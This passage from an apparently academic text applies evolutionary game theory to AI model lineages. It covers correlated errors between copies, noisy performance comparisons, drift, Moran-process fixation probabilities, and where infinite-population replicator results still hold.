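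Copies of one model can differ in their prompts, memory, tools and fine-tuning. Tieman and Markou argue that researchers should compare complete configurations, not just models. The evidence so far suggests that prompts alone add little independence. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt added less independence than changing the family. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's outputs remained similar even when prompts and sampling settings changed. Neither result rules out larger differences among agents that keep separate memories for months, or among models that customers have fine-tuned extensively.

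### Noisy payoffs and chance in replacement

Many copies do reduce one kind of chance, the noise in measured performance. Suppose one lineage succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks and another at 69 per cent. A developer tries both on the same number of tasks, keeps the one with the higher score and tosses a coin if they tie. If all results are independent, the worse lineage wins this often:

| Tasks per lineage | Worse lineage wins |
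|---|---|
| 100 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically never |

More copies can complete more tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable and has an effect like a higher selection intensity β. This benefit is limited if results within a lineage are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million tasks give about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the worse lineage again wins 44 per cent of the time.

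Even when everybody knows a lineage's performance precisely, a court ruling, a loss of funding or a failed training run can end it. If a behaviour had nothing to do with the event, the resulting change in its frequency is drift, and neither more copies nor better measurements reduce it. Similarly, chance had a large influence on which strategies took over in the 12-agent simulations, even though long matches made payoffs precise.

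### Which infinite-population conclusions hold

The running game needs one adjustment when its players are lineages, because copies of the same lineage can meet each other, whereas an individual never meets itself. If five equally large lineages mix at random, payoffs therefore depend on shares of the whole population, and the invasion barrier is exactly one quarter. A single A-lineage has a share of 20 per cent, so the infinite-population model predicts that it will fail.

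In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the ratios γ(1) to γ(4) are 1.1, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.56, and the exact formula gives

ρ = 1/(1 + 1.1 + 0.88 + 0.572 + 0.320) = 0.258.

A is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral variant, whose probability of doing so is 0.2. Among five single individuals, A's probability would be only 0.112. So for lineages, the infinite model gives the correct barrier and direction of selection, but not the outcome.

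Coexistence also doesn't last with so few lineages. In the earlier coexistence game at β = 1, 100 individuals kept both strategies for billions of generations, but with five lineages, two starting with one strategy and three with the other, one strategy disappears after about 44 pairwise comparisons. New model versions may bring it back, and if they appear often, the exact stationary distribution describes the population better than fixation probabilities do. A fixed N is also an approximation, because developers can add lineages as well as replace them.

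The replicator equation remains useful for variants that are already common and exist in many copies that persist or disappear independently, such as instructions that thousands of customers choose for themselves. It also gives a good short-run forecast when one variant is far better and people reliably choose it. It is least reliable for behaviours built into whole lineages, especially those that developers do not test.

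If nobody knows how independent the copies are, the analyst can repeat the calculation for a range of κ values. For the behaviour that starts in one of five lineages and is 10 per cent less fit, the probability of takeover ranges from 16 per cent at κ = 1 to almost zero at κ = 0. Records of which models operators retired, when and why would narrow this range more directly than further tests of whether models give the same wrong answers.
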